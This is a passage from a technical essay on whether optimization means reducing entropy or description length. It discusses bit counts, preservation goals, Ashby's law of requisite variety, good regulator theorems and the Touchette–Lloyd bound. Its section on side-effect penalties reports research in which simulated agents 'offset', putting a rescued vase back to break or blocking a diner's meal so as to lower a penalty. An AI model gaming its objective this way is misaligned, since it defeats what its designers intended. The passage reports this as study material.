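But the original objection was partly about stakes, because 0.415 bits might separate a good world from a terrible one. Wentworth replied, as described earlier, that one can rescale a utility function at will, so it doesn't by itself make any change large or small.

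He is right that replacing the 0 with minus a trillion changes nothing for an agent with only two levels of utility. So localdeity added a third level. Half of the liked states have utility 2 and the other half utility 1, while the disliked quarter gets 0, −100, or $-10^{100}$. Each of these three values gives the agent different preferences, because it changes which gambles the agent accepts. Suppose the agent can keep a state worth 1 or gamble on one worth 2, at some risk of a disliked state. If disliked states are worth 0, it accepts any risk below one half. At −100 it accepts a risk below 1 in 102, and at $-10^{100}$ a risk below about 1 in $10^{100}$.

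The agent in the last case would do almost anything to avoid a disliked state, but the number of bits is the same in all three cases. Avoiding the disliked states takes 0.415 bits, and reaching a state worth 2 takes 1.415. Rescaling can't remove the difference between these agents, so localdeity seems to me to be right about stakes. The world-saving switch in *Measuring Optimization Power* was already an example of this, since everything depends on the switch and setting it takes one bit.

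### Do bits track cost?

The remaining suggestion is that bits measure how hard a goal is to achieve. localdeity interpreted this as meaning that effort grows with the fraction by which the state space shrinks, or with the logarithm of that fraction. localdeity thought this might be better than no heuristic, but gave several cases where it fails.

Typing 100 digits of one's choice selects one sequence out of $10^{100}$, or about 332 bits. Making one's net worth exactly a trillion dollars, when it could be anything from zero to a trillion, selects one value out of about $10^{12}$, or 40 bits. Yet the typing takes about a minute, while hardly anyone could make the fortune. The digits would be harder to find by the blind search described above, but a person who can press keys doesn't search blindly. Yudkowsky had similarly noticed that when people see an obvious computer program that produces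 many solutions, they find the whole batch no more impressive than writing the program.

Typing and earning money may be too different to compare, so localdeity gave a self-contained case. A wall has ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and there are ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left column, and a third in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable, each person wants one arrangement out of about 1.7 × 10^13, which is 44 bits. But if the rocks start level with the bottom row, and raising one rock by one row takes one unit of work, then filling the bottom row takes no lifting, the left column takes 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 units, and the top row takes 90.

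Wentworth answered that the example looks at one subsystem while implicitly relying on the rest of the world. Lifting rocks uses energy, which people care about because it is limited and has many uses. Filling the top row means giving up other uses of that energy. He pointed out that the usual arguments for expected utility maximization rely on a resource of this kind. If a system could have reached the same state with less of the resource, it has done badly according to any utility function for which the resource is limited and has other uses.

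On this view, the lifting does require giving up bits, but elsewhere. Suppose nine units of work would otherwise set one switch that somebody wants set. Filling the left column then means giving up five bits of narrowing among the switches, and filling the top row means giving up ten. Wentworth compared this tradeoff between work and bits to temperature, which in thermodynamics determines how much adding energy to a system raises its entropy.

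I find this a good answer to the rocks example, but it changes what the bits measure. The 44 bits for the rocks still don't reflect the work. The loss from using the energy is a separate number, and calculating it requires knowing what else the energy could do and who would benefit. This matters most for agents with limited-scope goals. Someone who cares only about having the rocks in the top row has no other use for the energy, so they lose nothing by using it. Any loss falls on other people, and if they already have all they want, there is none.

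*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) develops a version of the shared-resource idea in which value is logarithmic in the resources an agent puts into each part of its goal. Agents with different goals can't compare their values directly, but they can trade a resource until an extra unit is worth the same to each of them, and the resulting price is a scale they share. But the logarithm never levels off, so more of the resource is always worth something. Qian accordingly says that the theory's laws don't cover goals with thresholds or satiation, which excludes both localdeity's agent and the one that wants ten clips.

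localdeity replied by taking the thermodynamics literally. A charged battery stores its energy in comparatively few possible states, while the same energy released as waste heat can be spread out in a great many ways. So if someone drains the battery to turn a huge stone die to a chosen face, the number of possible states goes up overall, even though we would call this costlier than leaving the battery charged. The effect is not subtle. One joule released as heat at room temperature adds about 3.5 × 10^20 bits of entropy, against the 2.6 bits gained by fixing one face of a die. A third person could spend the same energy setting 1,000 small dice, for a gain of about 2,585 bits. The energy cost is the same and the narrowing is a thousand times larger.

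localdeity concluded that it is easy to construct cases where how much the state space shrinks has little to do with either expected utility or cost, and guessed that the idea would be most useful as a first way to classify a completely alien utility function.

The dice example shows that the bits an agent gains don't measure what it gives up to gain them. It doesn't rule out measuring that loss in bits, because both dice jobs forgo the same alternative uses of the battery. Doing so would take an exchange rate between energy and bits, which neither side worked out. It isn't obvious that a single rate exists, since the same amount of energy can yield 2.6 bits or 2,585. One also has to decide whether to count the waste heat. Yudkowsky leaves it out because nobody cares about it. That seems sensible, but the number then describes only the variables someone cares about, not the whole physical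 world.

Machine learning researchers run into a similar problem when they use KL divergence to measure how far training has moved a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports clean trends in KL divergence for any one training method. But the relationship between divergence and optimization varies so much between methods that the paper advises against using KL divergence to compare how much they optimize. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without improving its reward, and a very small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

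### Which states, and with what weights

All the figures above depend on what counts as one state. localdeity noticed this in the trillion-dollar example. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the number of possible fortunes by 100 and adds about 6.6 bits, although the person is no richer and the goal is no harder.

A finer description doesn't always change the share of states that satisfy a goal. If we record only box 1, there are two states, and the agent that wants a clip in it likes one of them. If we record all 100 boxes, it likes $2^{99}$ out of $2^{100}$. The share is still one half because each original state was split into the same number of new ones. The share can change when the splitting is uneven. Suppose we also record which of eight ways a clip is lying in box 1. A full box now has eight states and an empty one has one, so the same goal covers eight ninths of the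 possibilities and takes 0.17 bits. Suppose instead that we ignore how the clip lies, and that a box without a clip always holds one of seven other objects, which we record. The goal now covers one state in eight and takes 3 bits.

The weights matter just as much. The table gives the bits needed to reach a best state on the shelf of 100 boxes under three ways of weighting the patterns. The first counts every pattern equally. The second gives every total from 0 to 100 clips the same weight, shared equally among the patterns with that total. The third gives each box an independent 1% chance of holding a clip, as might happen if people occasionally dropped one in by accident.

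| Goal | Patterns equal | Totals equal | 1% chance per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many clips as possible | 100 | 6.7 | 664 |
| At least ten clips | 2.4 × 10^-18 | 0.15 | 23.6 |
| Exactly ten clips | 56 | 6.7 | 23.8 |
| A clip in box 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.6 |

The agent that wants at least ten clips has the same utility function in every column, but almost all states satisfy its goal in the first column and only one in 13 million does in the last. Even the order of the goals changes, since getting a clip in box 1 takes more bits than getting ten clips anywhere in the first two columns and far fewer in the third. The figure of 0.415 bits also depends on how likely each state is when the world is left to itself. If the world had a 99.9% chance of ending up in a state that localdeity's agent dislikes, getting it into a liked state would take about 10 bits.

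However, the case against version 1 holds for any choice of weights, because there is always a utility function whose best states carry most of the weight. For example, if an agent is indifferent between all states, every state is among its best, so its best states carry all of the weight.

For a particular agent, the most natural weights are probably the chances of each outcome if the agent does nothing, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls the default distribution. A commenter on that post was reluctant to credit someone who is happy watching television at home with much optimization power. That outcome is extremely rare among all possible arrangements of the world's matter, but it may show almost no optimization when measured against what would have happened anyway. The same commenter observed that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and default weights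 would reflect that difference.

The weights can even make the bits match the work in the rocks example. Suppose that each unit of lifting makes an arrangement half as likely by default. The top row then takes 90 more bits than the bottom row, and the left column 45 more, exactly matching the work. But they match only because we used the work to set the weights.

The commenter made much the same complaint. Knowing that a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert requires already knowing a good deal about what makes tacos easy or hard to get, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal. So the commenter thought choosing the default distribution was "the entire problem". Default weights also don't always match effort. If one button produces the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco, pressing either takes the same small finger movement, but the first scores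 many more bits because the best possible world was far less likely to come about by default.

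## Goals that keep things as they are

The default distribution matters most for agents that want to keep things as they are. Such an agent can leave a room as it found it and still make a large difference, because the room would have changed without it.

### Preserving, not caring and not interfering

Suppose a guard in a gallery wants a vase to stay on its plinth. The guard has a preservation goal, for which the best outcomes are those where some feature of the world still has its initial value. A cleaner who doesn't care what happens to the vase ranks every outcome equally. An inspector who wants to have no influence on the vase has a non-interference goal, for which the best outcomes are those where the vase ends up wherever it would have without the inspector.

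Let $x_0$ be the state of the vase at the start, $x_T$ its state at the end, and $x'_T$ the state it would have reached by then without the agent. The guard's utility is 1 if $x_T = x_0$ and 0 otherwise. The inspector's is 1 if $x_T = x'_T$ and 0 otherwise. The cleaner's is the same whatever happens.

On a quiet night all three leave the vase alone, and a rock in the corner of the gallery has no effect on it either. But the cleaner could have smashed the vase without acting against any preference, so indifference doesn't predict inaction. The guard's goal is satiable, since the guard has everything they want from the first minute, but it is never finished, so the guard still has to stay all night.

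A thermostat set to 20 °C keeps a room at its starting temperature only if the room starts at 20 °C. If the room starts at 16 °C, the thermostat warms it by four degrees. The utility function that describes the thermostat depends only on the final temperature. A preservation goal in the strict sense also depends on the starting state, so its utility function has to rank pairs of starting and final states.

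### The thermostat in numbers

Suppose a room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees from 16 to 23 °C, and the room starts the day at 20 °C. Without a thermostat, draughts, sunshine and visitors make all eight temperatures equally likely by the end of the day, so the final temperature has an entropy of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. With a thermostat, the room is certain to end at 20 °C, so the entropy is zero.

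The entropy was also zero in the morning, when the room was certain to be at 20 °C. The entropy is therefore the same as it was at the start, but 3 bits lower than it would have been without the thermostat. With only a thermometer, which never interferes, the entropy would have risen by 3 bits since the morning, as it would have with no device at all.

| Device in the room | Entropy at the end | Change since the start | Difference from having no device |
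|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Thermometer | 3 | +3 | 0 |

If version 2 of the compression claim means that maximizing utility leaves less entropy than before, the thermostat is another counterexample. The thermostat fits version 2 if the outcome is instead compared with what would have happened without the agent, but an agent with a non-interference goal does not, because it does best when the two are the same.

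The comparison with absence can also fail for strict preservation. Suppose an agent keeps a room at whatever temperature it finds there, and an observer considers all eight possible starting temperatures equally likely. The observer's entropy over the final temperature is 3 bits with or without the agent. The agent changes only how the final temperature depends on the starting one. If the observer learns the starting temperature, their entropy over the final one falls to zero with the agent but stays at 3 bits without it.

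The 3 bits of entropy that the ordinary thermostat removes from the room's temperature move to the heating and cooling system, which has to end up in eight different settings to cancel eight different disturbances. The room and the system together have 3 bits of entropy whether the system is on or off. Turning it on shifts all the uncertainty from the temperature to the setting.

### When nothing disturbs the room

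Now suppose that the room is perfectly insulated and the gallery is closed. The thermostat never switches anything on, the guard sits in a chair, and the vase stays on its plinth, just as it would if only the rock were there. The guard and the rock have the same visible effect on the vase all night, but if someone moved it, only the guard would put it back.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint requires an optimizing system to move from a larger basin of attraction towards a small target set despite perturbations, which distinguishes the guard from the rock. The target set is the vase on its plinth, and the guard's basin includes every place in the gallery from which the guard would fetch it. If there is only the rock, a vase on the floor stays there, so the basin is no larger than the target set. Flint rules out a rock on a beach for the same reason. Its molecules stay bound together,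 but scattered molecules don't tend to assemble into the rock. A satellite also fails the requirement, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

One doubtful case under the definition is a guard who would grab a visitor's arm but couldn't mend a broken vase. If we describe only whether the vase is whole or broken, the guard never brings it from a bad state back to a good one, so the definition excludes the system, just as it excludes the bottle cap. If we also describe where the visitors are, the system can start with a hand reaching for the vase and end with the visitor at a safe distance. The definition then includes the system, although only our description has changed.

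Passing the test doesn't show that a system has a goal, either. A ball at the bottom of a valley rolls back after a push. Flint compares it with a ball that a robot returns to the bottom, even over barriers that would stop the ball from rolling. He concludes that the two systems differ in degree, because the one with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. But he gives no threshold at which robustness becomes optimization.

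A reviewer of the essay argued that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing, because a perturbed system that stays inside the basin will still move towards the target, by the definition of a basin. This seems right. If so, the difference between the guard and the rock is the size of the basin relative to the target set. We can learn very little about this by watching a system that nobody disturbs.

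### Regulation and the law of requisite variety

Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), treated preservation as the central case. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he describes regulation as keeping certain "essential variables" within acceptable limits despite disturbances that could push them out. In a heated water-bath, for example, the variable might be the temperature, which has to stay between 36 and 37 °C, and the disturbances might be cold draughts or cold objects dropped in.

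He imagines choosing between two such baths after testing each for a day. The better one has the flatter temperature record, from which the buyer can learn nothing about the disturbances that reached the bath. Similarly, if an air conditioner works perfectly and the blinds are drawn, nobody in the room can tell whether it is hot outside. A good regulator, in his terms, blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the essential variables, where "variety" is the number of distinguishable possibilities or the logarithm of that number.

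Ashby also requires the regulator to keep the variable within the desired range. A constant temperature isn't enough, since a bath that stays at exactly 50 °C gives no information about the disturbances either, yet is scalding.

His law of requisite variety says how many different responses a regulator needs. He derives it from a game on a table whose rows are disturbances and whose columns are responses. The disturber picks a row, the regulator sees it and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. The main assumption is that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so with a fixed response, different disturbances always have different results. To get the same outcome in two rows, the regulator has to use two different columns. With *c* columns, it can therefore get any one outcome in at most *c* rows. If there are *r* rows, at least *r*/*c* different outcomes must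 remain. In logarithms, with $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ for the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, this is

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

In the thermostat example, eight possible disturbances change the temperature by −4 to +3 degrees. To hold the room at one temperature, the thermostat needs at least eight settings, or 3 bits of variety. If it could only choose once a day between adding four degrees and doing nothing, it would have 1 bit, and at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits would remain in the outcome. It can achieve this minimum by adding four degrees whenever the disturbance is negative, which leaves the room at 20, 21, 22 or 23 °C. Household thermostats need only on and off settings because they switch many times a day, and the number of possible sequences doubles with each switching decision.

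Some of the variety may disappear without any response from the regulator. If thick walls reduce the eight disturbances to four different effects, with two disturbances for each effect, the regulator needs only four settings. In Ashby's extended version of the law, each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, and the bound falls by another $\log_2 k$ bits. *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes this reduction as buffering. If the buffering is complete, the regulator doesn't have to respond at all. Ashby's examples of passive protection include the tortoise's shell, which reduces a variety of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. His example of the other extreme is a fencer without armour, who has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust.

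The law is a result about arranging outcomes in a table, and Ashby says that it doesn't depend on experiment. It gives a minimum, so having enough responses doesn't guarantee success, because the responses also have to depend on the disturbances. In the entropy version, the minimum rises by any uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. A heating system that picks one of eight settings at random, regardless of the disturbance, has 3 bits of variety but leaves at least 3 bits in the outcome.

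Keeping things as they are can therefore require a lot of control. If any combination of the hundred switches in the earlier example might flip overnight, a guard who has to restore them all needs $2^{100}$ different responses, one for each combination, whereas leaving the switches alone requires none.

### What makes a good regulator

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider three criteria for successful regulation. The first is that every outcome falls in a set of good ones, the second is that the root-mean-square error is small, and the third, which they adopt, is that the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. They say the criteria tend to agree when the outcome can be measured on a numerical scale, but concede that a mathematician could find exceptions.

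Suppose that any temperature from 19 to 22 °C is good. A thermostat that leaves the room at 19, 20, 21 or 22 °C equally often always achieves a good outcome, even though the final temperature has 2 bits of entropy. If a faulty thermostat always holds the room at 16 °C, the entropy is zero but the outcome is always bad. Minimal entropy can therefore be evidence that an agent controls the outcome without being evidence that it preserves what it should.

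Conant and Ashby also distinguish two kinds of regulator. An error-controlled regulator reacts only after the variable it regulates has changed. A cause-controlled regulator detects the disturbance itself and can, in principle, cancel it completely. Cows use both methods. A centre in the brain raises heat production if the blood cools, but when ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold and the blood gets warmer without cooling first. Most room thermostats are error-controlled. Ours can still have zero entropy, because we recorded only whole degrees and the thermostat may correct changes of a tenth of a degree.

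Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator with minimal outcome entropy chooses its action as a function of the system's state. If a regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state. If several actions produce that outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them. Its actions are then a "mapped version" of the system's states, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

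This argument assumes that the state and the action together determine the outcome, and that the frequencies of the states stay fixed or change only slowly. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth points out that it also assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and only one distribution of outcomes has minimal entropy. He finds the argument's notion of a model "rather silly", since a regulator that copied its input would count as one. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, also objects that this definition covers systems that don't use an internal model. Wentworth replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then acts on the probabilities of the system's states given what it has observed, so it doesn't need perfect knowledge. Wentworth wasn't sure whether the same holds for minimal entropy.

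Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) return to good sets in a more recent version, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They call an agent a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of joint states of agent and environment that the two never leave once they are in it. For a thermostat, the good states might be those with a temperature between 19 and 25 °C. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though the beliefs may be trivial.

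By this definition, the rock in the closed gallery is a good regulator of the vase. If the vase is on its plinth and nothing will ever disturb it, the vase and the rock together stay in a good state forever. The definition doesn't compare this with what would happen without the rock. Virgo and colleagues accept that the good set comes from the observer, who has decided to treat the system as an agent with that goal. To distinguish a guard from a rock, their definition needs a further comparison, either with the agent's absence or with a wider range of disturbances.

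### Baselines in work on side effects

Researchers who want artificial agents to do a job without breaking things along the way also have to choose a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

$$\text{reward for the task} - \beta \times \text{deviation from the baseline}$$

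The number β sets how much the deviation matters. The deviation can be measured from any of three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

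Suppose a room starts a cold night at 20 °C and would lose one degree an hour without heating, but a heater keeps it at 20 °C. If the deviation is the difference in degrees, with one penalty at the end of each hour, the three baselines give these results after four hours.

| Baseline | Temperature for comparison | Deviation in the fourth hour | Total over four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 20 °C | 0 | 0 |
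| Inaction | 16 °C | 4 | 10 |
| Stepwise inaction | 19 °C | 1 | 4 |

The inaction baseline penalizes the warmth from the first hour again in every later hour, which can give an agent a reason to undo its own work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated environments, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an agent that has rescued it keeps being penalized for the difference. After collecting the reward, the agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The starting-state baseline gives no reason to do this, because the vase was intact at the start. Neither does the stepwise baseline, since doing nothing after the rescue leaves the vase off the belt.

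In the experiments, the result also depended on the measure of deviation. One measure, unreachability, is how hard it is for the agent to return to the baseline state. Another, relative reachability, is how much harder states have become to reach, averaged over all states. With the inaction baseline, both measures led to offsetting when more distant states counted as harder to reach. When it only mattered whether the agent could reach a state at all, taking the vase off the belt incurred no penalty because the agent could put it back, and there was nothing to offset. A variant of relative reachability that also penalized making states easier to reach still led to offsetting in this case. None of the measures led to offsetting with the stepwise baseline.

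The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would also break if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues compare two imagined futures at each step, one in which the agent does nothing after its latest action and one in which it did nothing instead of that action. When the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase breaks only in the first future.

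"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving a car along a winding road stops acting at any point, the car crashes. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too. A better baseline might be to keep following the road, but such baselines are hard to define without designing one for each task.

### When someone else is about to act

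If nothing besides the agent changes the world, the starting state is the same as the state the world would reach without the agent, so preservation and non-interference recommend the same actions. They recommend different actions when someone else is about to change something.

Suppose a visitor will carry off the vase unless somebody intervenes. The vase is on its plinth in the starting state and gone in the state without intervention. Stopping the visitor has a utility of 1 for the guard and 0 for the inspector, and letting the visitor take the vase reverses these values. No action can satisfy both goals, because the vase can't be both on the plinth and gone.

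Another environment from Krakovna and colleagues suggests that the guard's goal can be the worse one to give an agent, even if it may seem obviously better in this example. A belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the sushi from the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability as the measure, the agent removed the dish, preventing the meal. It scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so trying to avoid side effects made things worse. With either of the inaction baselines, the agent nearly always left the sushi alone.

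The starting-state baseline didn't cause interference with every measure. Under unreachability, the agent couldn't restore the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. The penalty therefore gave the agent no reason to touch the sushi or to leave it alone.

The thief and the diner both make an irreversible change that the agent didn't cause. People want the agent to stop the thief but not the diner, and neither baseline contains that information. A goal of preserving the vase and ignoring the sushi would give the right result in both cases, but only because its designer has already decided which changes to prevent.

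Whether an agent has interfered also depends on what counts as inaction. Krakovna and colleagues mention that Armstrong and Levinstein define it as the agent never having been switched on. Suppose a gallery guard sits still all night and prevents a theft simply by being visible. By the equivalent of that definition, the guard has interfered, because the comparison is with a gallery that never hired a guard, but he hasn't if the comparison is with a guard who is present and takes no action.

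## Goals that call for variety, and what entropy reduction reveals

The guard and the thermostat succeed by keeping variety out. For other goals the failures are all alike and the successes differ.

In the comments on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Sonata Green describes a pigeon keeper who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, a goal that can also increase entropy. A plain wall is the simplest kind, and each added hole allows more arrangements while there is plenty of room left. Suppose the wall has 20 possible places for holes but would collapse with more than ten. There is one plain wall, but there are 184,756 possible walls with ten holes. A builder who cuts ten holes in randomly chosen places in a plain wall achieves the best possible result and raises the wall's entropy from 0 to about 17.5 bits.

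Wentworth replied that walls full of holes need long labels because there are so many of them, but the code can give smooth walls even longer ones. This works here, since if each hole is worth one unit of utility and the weights are $2^{u}$, the plain wall's label is about 28.3 bits and each ten-hole wall's is about 18.3. The builder shortens the description by 10 bits while raising the entropy by 17.5.

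Another commenter compared the compression idea to the Anna Karenina principle, that happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The wall example reverses this, because the walls that meet the goal differ from one another while those that fail are alike.

A user called tailcalled described a server held up by a badly written algorithm. When someone speeds the algorithm up, a wide range of unknown but presumably useful tasks immediately use the freed capacity, so the server's memory could be in many more states than before. tailcalled thought the answer was again to give the undesirable states extra-long labels, even if those states are simpler and more uniform, but worried that this could produce weights with no finite sum. Wentworth instead said that the thing being compressed is the optimization target, which here is probably the program's running time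 rather than the state of the whole machine. tailcalled replied that the ultimate goal probably has something to do with the business. If so, a shorter running time matters only because it makes those varied tasks possible.

Neither the builder nor the server's owner needs randomness. The builder could cut the same ten holes every time, and the entropy would stay at zero. A poker player does need to be unpredictable. Suppose she is equally likely to hold a winning hand or a worthless one, and she can bet the size of the pot or check, which ends the betting. She should always bet with the winning hand. If she never bluffs, her opponent can fold whenever she bets, and if she always bluffs, the opponent can always call. In both cases she wins half the pot on average. If she bets half of her worthless hands, a third of her bets are bluffs. The opponent then does equally well by calling or folding,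 and her average rises to three quarters of the pot.

Even so, she doesn't value variety for its own sake. The expected utility of a random choice is an average over its options, so it can't exceed the utility of the best one. Randomizing helps only because the opponent responds to her strategy. "Bluff half the time" is therefore a target distribution rather than a utility function over final states. The agents studied by Da Costa and colleagues try to match distributions of this kind.

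### What remains of the small set

If a code is built from the preferences, a short label means only that a state is preferred. Each ten-hole wall has a shorter label than the plain wall, even though there are almost 200,000 ten-hole walls and only one plain wall.

Choosing the target variable afterwards has a similar effect. Running time is a reasonable choice for the server, but if any variable is allowed, one can always choose the agent's own utility. An agent that gets everything it wants always reaches maximum utility, however many states share that maximum. The narrowing to a single value then follows from the agent's success and gives no further information about its goal.

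A claim about small sets is more informative if we fix the variables and the way of counting states before looking at what the agent wants. The wall is then a real exception, because the builder turns one possible state into many.

### A premise about steering

Whether "small" is meant literally matters for a theorem that Wentworth hopes someone will prove. Thomas Kwa stated the theorem in another comment on the same post and offered a $5,000 prize. It would show that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a relatively small part of their state space, the system very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth adds that the steering has to be robust.

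Wentworth defines a search process as a component that takes in any problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. The world model is a component that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each has to be largely separate from the rest of the system. Wentworth would give no credit for a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts, so the good regulator theorem would not qualify.

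Commenters proposed systems that seem to steer without having either component. A black hole draws distant matter into a small region, a pathogen can make a whole population cough, and a nuclear bomb reliably rearranges everything within its range. One reader replied that a pathogen that doesn't evolve fails to steer robustly, since people develop immunity and invent vaccines. The commenter who proposed the bomb conceded that it leaves things in a high-entropy configuration, which may not be a small part of the state space.

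But the requirement that excludes the bomb also excludes the builder who cuts holes at random. It leaves out several agents from earlier sections too: localdeity's agent, which is satisfied with three quarters of all states; the inspector in the gallery, who wants the vase to end up wherever it would have ended up anyway; and the person who cares only about the lamp beside them, who isn't steering anything distant. Any of these agents could have a detailed world model and plan carefully, and the poker player has to reason about what her opponent will infer from a bet. The theorem wouldn't apply to them, so they wouldn't refute it, but nobody could use it to argue that a system has no world model because it doesn't narrow the range of outcomes.

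Wentworth refers readers to *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* to explain what he means by steering into a small part of the state space. If he means shortening a description under a code built from preferences, the builder satisfies the premise, but so does the bomb if the code assigns short labels to rubble. On this reading, the premise must restrict which codes count.

One commenter also doubted that the two components have to be separate. A program could improve a plan by repeatedly sampling possible worlds and adjusting the plan a little for each, with larger adjustments for worlds that fit the evidence better. It should end up with the same plan as a program that first models the world and then plans, but it never stores an overall model of the world. This generally takes more computation, though, and the commenter thought it would be very interesting to prove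 that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

One proved result does lead from entropy reduction to information, though not to internal structure. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a system that starts in state *X*, a controller that takes action *A*, and the resulting state *X′*. They show that

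$$H(X) - H(X') \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A)$$

- The left side is the entropy that the controller removes.
- $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the most entropy that any blind policy can remove, over all possible starting distributions. A blind policy chooses its action without regard to *X*, for example by always doing the same thing or by tossing a coin.
- $I(X;A)$ is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits by which learning the action reduces one's uncertainty about the starting state. It is zero for a blind policy.

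If an agent removes more entropy than any blind policy could, its actions must carry at least as much information about the starting state as the extra entropy removed.

In the two-state example, a controller can leave a bit alone or flip it. Suppose the bit is a switch equally likely to be up or down. A blind agent can't remove any entropy, because flipping a switch in an unknown position leaves it in an unknown position. An agent with a sensor can choose to flip the switch only when the sensor shows that it is down.

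| Agent | Final entropy | Entropy removed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor right 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Perfect sensor | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing each bit of entropy takes one bit of information. The figures are the same for an agent that wants the switch down, because the theorem doesn't depend on which position the agent prefers.

If we add a third action, a spring that pushes the switch up from either position, a blind agent can remove the whole bit by always releasing the spring. $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is then 1, and the theorem no longer requires any information. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the original controller needed information only because neither of its actions could merge two states into one.

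Touchette and Lloyd prove the theorem in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* by treating an informed controller as a collection of blind ones. Whenever the agent takes a particular action, it does exactly what a blind agent would do if it always took that action and started from the states that prompt the action. The entropy removed on those occasions is at most $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$. Averaging over the actions gives $H(X\mid A) - H(X'\mid A) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}$. The starting entropy $H(X)$ exceeds $H(X\mid A)$ by exactly the mutual information, and the final entropy $H(X')$ is at least $H(X'\mid A)$, so the theorem follows.

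The proof also shows why the blind policy may choose its starting distribution. Suppose a safe has one of two equally likely combinations. The right one opens it, and the wrong one jams it in one of eight equally likely ways. An agent that knows the combination uses one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. A blind agent opens the safe half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 2.5, so it removes −1.5 bits. With −1.5 in place of $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$, the inequality would be 1 ≤ −0.5, which is false. If the blind agent may start with a safe whose combination is certain, it removes 0 bits, and the inequality holds.

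Keeping things as they are can also require information. In the chaotic systems that Touchette and Lloyd study, entropy grows at each step whichever action the controller takes. If the slowest growth any action allows is λ bits per step, the controller has to gather at least λ bits per step to stop the entropy from rising.

The same argument does not help with expected utility. Suppose the agent wants the switch up, which is worth 1, and has only the two original actions. With a perfect sensor, it gains half a unit on average. But a blind agent that always flips gains a whole unit if the switch starts down, so letting the blind agent choose its starting distribution makes the comparison uninformative. No policy's average gain can exceed the gain from the best single pairing of state and action, and a blind agent can match that gain by starting in that state and always taking that action.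 Entropy behaves differently because an average of several distributions can be more uncertain than any one of them. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with also extending the analysis beyond entropy to convex cost functions.

### Where the entropy goes

Thermodynamics prevents an agent from lowering the entropy of everything at once. At the finest level of description, the laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of the whole world never turn into the same state. If a switch ends up in the same position wherever it started, something else must differ depending on its starting position.

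Daniel C, a writer on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes three ways an agent can reduce a system's entropy. It can release heat into its surroundings, as the spring does when it snaps the switch into place. It can transfer the entropy to its own memory by measuring the system as it acts. Or it can use information it already has. Suppose the agent's memory already contains a copy of the switch's position. The switch and the memory each have one bit of entropy, but because they always match, their combined entropy is also one bit. When the agent sets the switch to a known position, the switch's entropy falls to zero while the memory keeps its one bit, so the total doesn't change.

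The entropy remains in the memory until the agent clears it for reuse. Clearing it moves the bit somewhere else, which releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. Touchette and Lloyd state the corresponding limit for blind control, which is that the controller and its environment together gain at least as much entropy as the system loses. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes a counterpart of their theorem for physical entropy when a controller acts repeatedly.

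Version 2 of the compression claim can therefore hold only for a part of the physical world, never for all of it.

### A goal distribution in place of low entropy

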